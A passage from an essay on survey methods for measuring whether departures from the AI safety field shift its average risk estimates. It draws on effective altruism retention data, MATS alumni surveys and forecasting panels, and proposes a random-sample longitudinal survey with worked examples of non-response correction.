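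The page could instead give only the number who declined, and cover the whole field so that a small institute's few leavers would be harder to identify. Leavers could also choose between a signed public statement and a confidential one used only in a pooled average. Readers could examine a person's reasons in the signed statements, but the confidential ones would probably be a better source for the average, since almost no directors use their legal right to put their objections on file.

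## Alumni surveys and panels that keep asking after departure

A leaving statement records what someone believed in the last week of a job. It misses people who drift away without a leaving date and people who change their minds a year later. An alumni survey, sent to former members or participants, can reach both groups. By then most of them no longer need a reference, so they may answer more candidly.

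Former members are hard to find. An organiser can survey present members by posting a link on the community's forum or in its newsletter, but former members have mostly stopped reading both. The organiser has to write to each of them, using a list of names and addresses that somebody made while they were still members. Asking around afterwards tends to reach people who still have friends in the community, as the student who tried it in effective altruism found.

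The organiser also needs the list to know how many people did not answer. If 50 former members respond to an open invitation, they could be most of those who left or 2% of them.

### Leaving and going silent

Most measurements of how many people leave come from effective altruism and are now old. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate 10 per cent of their income, used to check in with members about once a year. Wildeford's *EA Survey 2018* quotes its figures from 2014. Each year 1.7 per cent of members announced that they were leaving, and nearly three times as many, 4.7 per cent, "went silent", meaning the organisation had not heard from them for two years.

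At those rates, 8 per cent of members would have left over five years if everyone who went silent was still donating, and 28 per cent if none of them were. Wildeford's estimate of 26 per cent is near the top of that range because Wildeford assumed that most of the silent members had stopped donating.

Wildeford looked for better evidence in the movement's own surveys, which let people give an email address. Of those who gave one in 2017, 27 per cent gave the same address in 2018. Many of the others had probably changed address, left the optional question blank or skipped a survey, so the figure doesn't show that nearly three-quarters of the group left the movement in a year. Among people who gave an address in 2015, 16 per cent reappeared in 2017 and 15 per cent in 2018, which is hardly any further loss.

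A second method compares respondent counts across surveys. About 1,500 people took the 2014 survey, and 885 of those who took the 2018 survey said they had joined by 2014. The ratio is 59 per cent, so Wildeford put retention at around 60 per cent after four or five years. But the ratio also depends on how many of the remaining members answer. Suppose there were 3,000 members in 2014, half of whom took the survey. Four years later, 885 of the 3,000 might answer because 2,400 remained (80 per cent retention) and 37 per cent of those took the survey, or because 1,200 remained (40 per cent retention) and 74 per cent did.

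Wildeford thought the method probably overstated retention, since early members who had missed the first survey could appear in a later one. On the movement's forum, where the same analysis was posted as *EA Survey 2018 Series*, a reader replied that people tire of filling in the questionnaire every year, which would make retention look too low. Wildeford agreed that the true rate was hard to estimate.

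Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on ‘value drift’*, compared this estimate with five others.

| Group | People | Period | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintances of one member who gave about half their income | 16 | 5 years | 44% |
| Early team of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 9 years | 18% |
| People at a weekend retreat in 2014 | 69 | 6 years | 14% |
| Respondents to the 2014 survey | 1,500 | 4 years | 40% |
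| People who made the largest career changes on the advice of 80,000 Hours | about 27 | about 2 years | 0% |
| Members of Giving What We Can | not stated | 5 years | 23% |

The estimates vary partly because the groups define dropping out differently. The 44 per cent in the first row includes people who went from giving half their income to giving a tenth. Without them, the figure is about 12 per cent.

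The retreat provides the most useful estimate because its organisers kept the attendance list. Six years later, Todd and several colleagues went through the 69 names and judged that about ten people had dropped out. The dropouts included only one of the 24 speakers and none of the 14 staff. Nobody had to answer a questionnaire, so non-response could not distort the result. But this method could show only whether a person was still around, not what that person now believed.

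Todd guessed that 10 per cent of the most committed and socially connected members would drop out or become less involved over five years, compared with 40 per cent of people who had signed the pledge and had little other contact. Todd cautioned that the movement had not yet been through a major scandal. FTX collapsed two years later, so the estimates come from a calmer period.

Ten per cent over five years is about 2 per cent a year, far below the 15 per cent assumed earlier for members who accept the shared estimate. When ordinary departures are this rare, a single exit from the committed core could be better evidence of doubt than the earlier example suggests. But Todd counted people who gave up on the whole movement, which is much rarer than changing jobs.

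### What training programmes ask their alumni

AI safety training programmes know who took part, so they already have the list that an alumni survey needs. But only 46 per cent of the alumni whom MATS surveyed in 2024 answered. Of those who did, 78 per cent reported that they were still working on alignment. The share among all the alumni surveyed could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the others were still working on it, to 90 per cent, if all of them were.

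Only one of the 72 people counted in that survey was working on AI capabilities, or making AI systems more powerful. Two more alumni with such jobs answered in September 2024, too late to be counted. MATS points out that adding only these two would be misleading, because several others also answered late. Even so, their late replies are slight evidence that people who have moved away from a programme's aims take longer to respond.

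MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 answers. It reported 446 fellows over four years in an advertisement for its summer 2026 programme, so perhaps a little over a quarter of them answered. MATS warns in its analysis that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni. The analysis also gives inconsistent figures for the share who worked for AI safety organisations, with between 83 and 100 per cent for each group of fellows in a table but 50 to 80 per cent or more in the summary.

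According to the advertisement, about 80 per cent of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. *Where do AI safety fellows go* gives a similar figure based on LinkedIn profiles. Using profiles avoids non-response but misses anyone who does not list the fellowship, which could include people who have turned against the field. Its author also judged by eye, with some help from AI tools, whose work counted as AI safety.

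None of these exercises reports a risk estimate. The 2025 survey results cover jobs, funding, publications and what respondents thought the programme had done for them. In 2024, one respondent told MATS that the experience had left them feeling out of place in the AI safety community and less interested in the subject. So some disaffected alumni do answer, but this reply doesn't reveal whether the person had come to think the risk was smaller.

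In *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement, MATS acknowledges that its view of its own impact is more qualitative than it should be, although the programme directs tens of millions of dollars a year to AI safety research. The analyst will build a reliable supply of data on what happens to fellows, and adding a question about risk would take almost no extra work.

### When only half the leavers answer

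Even a survey with the right question may miss the people whose answers would change the result most. NIMLAS's *Attrition Research Review* (2026), from the University of Michigan, lists features of long-running studies that earlier researchers have linked to dropout, including frequent questionnaires, demanding or intrusive questions, and a weak bond between participants and the study. A former researcher who thinks the field has exaggerated the danger has little reason to feel a bond with a survey about it.

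In the community of 100, suppose that half of the 24 leavers answer, and that those with low estimates are the least likely to.

| Risk estimate | Leavers | Leavers who answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 3 |
| 10% | 9 | 4 |
| 30% | 3 | 3 |
| 70% | 2 | 2 |
| All | 24 | 12 |
| Average estimate | 14.2% | 23% |

A response rate of 50 per cent is slightly better than MATS achieved in 2024. Yet if the organiser assumes that the twelve who responded are typical of all the leavers, the estimated average for the original 100 members is 28.5 per cent. The true average is 26.4 per cent and the average for the stayers alone is 30.3 per cent, so the survey removes less than half of the error that comes from counting only the stayers.

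One remedy is to choose some of the non-responders at random and pursue them until they answer. The organiser might phone six of the twelve, offer to pay for their time and, if necessary, ask only for the probability. The twelve silent leavers have an average estimate of 5.3 per cent, and the average of six chosen at random will usually be close to that. Using the six's average for all twelve brings the leavers' average back to about 14 per cent. The choice of six would typically shift the average for the whole community by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

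The six must be chosen at random, because those easiest to reach would probably resemble the people who had already answered. Nearly all six must also reply, because if the three firmest doubters among them still refuse, the original bias returns on a smaller scale.

Another remedy is to give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom answer:

weighted average = Σ(x / r) / Σ(1 / r)

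where x is a person's estimate, r is the chance that someone like that person answers, and Σ means the sum over everyone who did. Three of the ten leavers at 2 per cent answered, so r is 0.3 and each of their answers counts 3.3 times. Answers from those at 10 per cent count 2.25 times, and the rest count once. The result is 14.2 per cent, which is exactly right.

In practice the organiser can't know that three out of ten people at 2 per cent answered, since the other seven haven't revealed their estimates. The weights have to be based on existing records, such as what each person said when last surveyed as a member. Suppose the leavers now at 2 per cent had said 10 per cent then, and everyone else had given the same figure as now. The organiser would have 19 people on record at 10 per cent, and would give equal weight to the seven of them who answered. The average would be 14.8 per cent,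 which is still close. But if all 24 leavers had said 30 per cent when last surveyed, every answer would get the same weight and the average would stay at 23 per cent. Weighting can therefore correct only for doubts that members expressed before they left.

People may also be able to predict whether they will stop responding. Kolenikov examined whether survey panel members' ratings of how likely they were to take part again could predict who would drop out. Such a question takes a few seconds to answer and would give the organiser something else to base the weights on.

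The third remedy is to assume nothing about the people who did not answer, and to report the lowest and highest averages their answers could have produced. The 76 stayers average 30.3 per cent. If none of the 24 leavers answers, they might all put the risk at 0 or all at 100, so the average for the original 100 members lies anywhere from 23 to 47 per cent. If 12 leavers answer and average 14.2 per cent, the range narrows to about 25 to 37. If those 12 average 23 per cent, as in the table, it is about 26 to 38. The true average of 26.4 is inside all three ranges.

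The width of the range depends only on how many people are missing:

width in percentage points = 100 × people who did not answer / people in the original group

All three ranges include the stayers' average of 30.3 per cent, so an organiser who has answers from half of the leavers still can't tell whether the departures raised or lowered the average. If the leavers who answer average 14.2 per cent, at least 20 of the 24 must answer before the whole range falls below 30.3 per cent.

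An organiser can narrow the 25 to 37 range by assuming that nobody who stayed silent puts the risk above 70 per cent, the highest figure anyone in the community gave. The top of the range then falls to 33. If the organiser publishes both ranges, readers who reject the assumption can use the wider one.

### Forecasters who quit and forecasters who stay

A panel recruits people as individuals and keeps surveying them whatever job they hold, so researchers don't have to search for former members. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has run several panels on AI risk.

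The first was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's later follow-up, 169 people took part. Some were experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They estimated the chance of various disasters and could earn money by persuading one another.

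A reader of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 19 per cent of the superforecasters and 51 per cent of the experts dropped out. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of two versions of the tournament paper, reports that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished. The reader suspected that the remaining experts were unusually open to strange ideas and therefore unusually ready to believe in catastrophe, which is possible, but nobody tested the participants' personalities.

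The participants who commented on the announcement mostly blamed the workload. One gradually lost motivation after spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback from mostly anonymous teammates. Another sometimes found the tournament a drag but kept going for the money and out of a sense of commitment.

Everyone made initial forecasts alone before discussing them, so the institute could compare the early forecasts of people who quit with those of people who finished. According to *Deep Analysis*, the published paper includes the dropouts' forecasts where relevant but has no formal analysis of whether their departure biased the results, although outside reviewers had raised the question.

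The answer could affect one of the tournament's main findings. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. If experts who were starting to doubt their own estimates were also more likely to quit, those who finished would look more stubborn than the whole group was. One participant thought that dropout had contributed to the lack of agreement but that other causes mattered more.

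The tournament also suggests that people who think the danger is small are not always the least likely to answer. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 1 per cent, and the median expert put it at 6 per cent, yet far fewer superforecasters dropped out. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. But nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who presumably enjoy this kind of work. Their persistence shows that disagreement alone doesn't always keep people away, although a disappointed former researcher may be harder to interest.

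A panel can also show who forecasts well. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had known answers, and the institute found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. A panel of AI safety researchers could compare leavers with stayers. If the leavers were better at predicting what AI systems would do next, the field would have a reason to take their lower risk estimates seriously.

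*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's newer panel, which surveys 339 experts each month, including leading computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. The institute plans to continue for three years and also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's eighth survey, in mid-2026, repeated a question from the first. Repeating a question lets an organiser separate changes of mind from changes in membership. If the panel's average rises from 20 to 25 per cent, but people who answered both times average 20 per cent each time, the whole rise comes from a change in who answered.

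The experts took a median of 44 minutes over each survey, or nearly nine hours a year. That is a lot to ask of someone who has lost interest in the subject, and NIMLAS lists both frequency and effort among the features associated with dropout. The institute also chose its panellists for their prominence, so the panel probably includes few junior safety researchers. It is a good model for following people from job to job, but it can't show how departures have changed the AI safety field's average.

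### A survey of 400 people

Todd described the ideal study in 2020. The organiser would choose a sample of people in advance, record whatever might predict who drops out, and try to contact all of them five years later. An AI safety study could follow the same plan with a few additions.

The organiser would first list everyone who worked in the field on a particular day, including people without ties to a safety organisation, using staff pages, fellowship records and recent conference papers. The organiser would then draw 400 people at random from the list and ask each for a personal email address, a phone number and the name of a friend who would know how to find them.

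Surveying the whole field would be less informative than surveying a random sample, unless the organiser could follow up with everyone. If half of 1,100 people answered, the possible range for the average of all 1,100 would be 50 points wide. If 95 per cent of a random sample of 400 answered, the range would be 5 points wide, and sampling would add a standard error of only about 1 point.

The questionnaire should take ten minutes and go out once a year. It should ask for a risk estimate for a fixed date, how far safety work can reduce the danger, and whether the person still spends at least half their working time on it. People who have stopped should be asked why, and whether their risk estimate had changed beforehand. Everyone should also rate how likely they are to answer next year.

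One risk question could come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2. A Harvard audience averaged 50.5 per cent on a slightly altered version before the event, probably in part because people who fear AI are more likely to attend a talk about it. The question would allow comparison with researchers outside the safety field, but it specifies no date, so it can't replace the first question.

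The wording must not change from year to year. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. A commenter on its 2023 study thought that extinction was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome. A leaver who heard one term and a stayer who heard the other might therefore seem to disagree when they did not. Even careful organisers can misreport an answer. The institute at first reported that experts gave a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. According to a correction noted in *Introducing LEAP* (2025), it had actually asked them what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid.

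Leavers and stayers should answer in the same month, so that news about AI affects both groups equally. The survey should run for at least five years, because Todd expected people to drop out mostly in their early years and a single round would miss most departures.

As with exit interviews, a university team should run the survey, with money from outside the field. Open Philanthropy helped fund both the institute's 2023 study and its newer panel, but someone who has left and thinks the foundation has overstated the danger may not want to answer a survey it paid for. The team should store names separately from answers and link them with a code, similar to how the movement's own surveys encrypted email addresses. It should publish results only for the whole field.

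This would cost $110,000 a year if the team paid each person $50, spent another $200 on each of the 150 who ignored the first request, and employed a manager at $60,000 a year. That is small compared with the tens of millions of dollars that MATS alone directs to research.

The team should decide before the first round what result would count as a small effect. The amount by which departures shift the average is

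shift = share who left × (stayers' average − leavers' average)

where both averages use estimates from the same round. Suppose 60 of the 400 leave in the first year and 95 per cent of each group answer, with the stayers averaging 30 per cent and the leavers 27. The shift is 0.15 × 3, or about half a point. If everyone who did not answer held whichever extreme view would widen the gap most, the shift would be 1.2 points, and chance in drawing the sample could add about another point. A shift of 2 points or so is small compared with the gap between safety researchers and other AI experts, so a result like this would show that selective exit had done little to the average that year.

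Showing the same over five years would be harder. With 15 per cent leaving each year, more than half of the original 400 would be gone, and even if 95 per cent of each group answered, the range for the shift would be nearly 6 points wide. The team would have to rely partly on weighting the answers, using the estimates people gave before they left.
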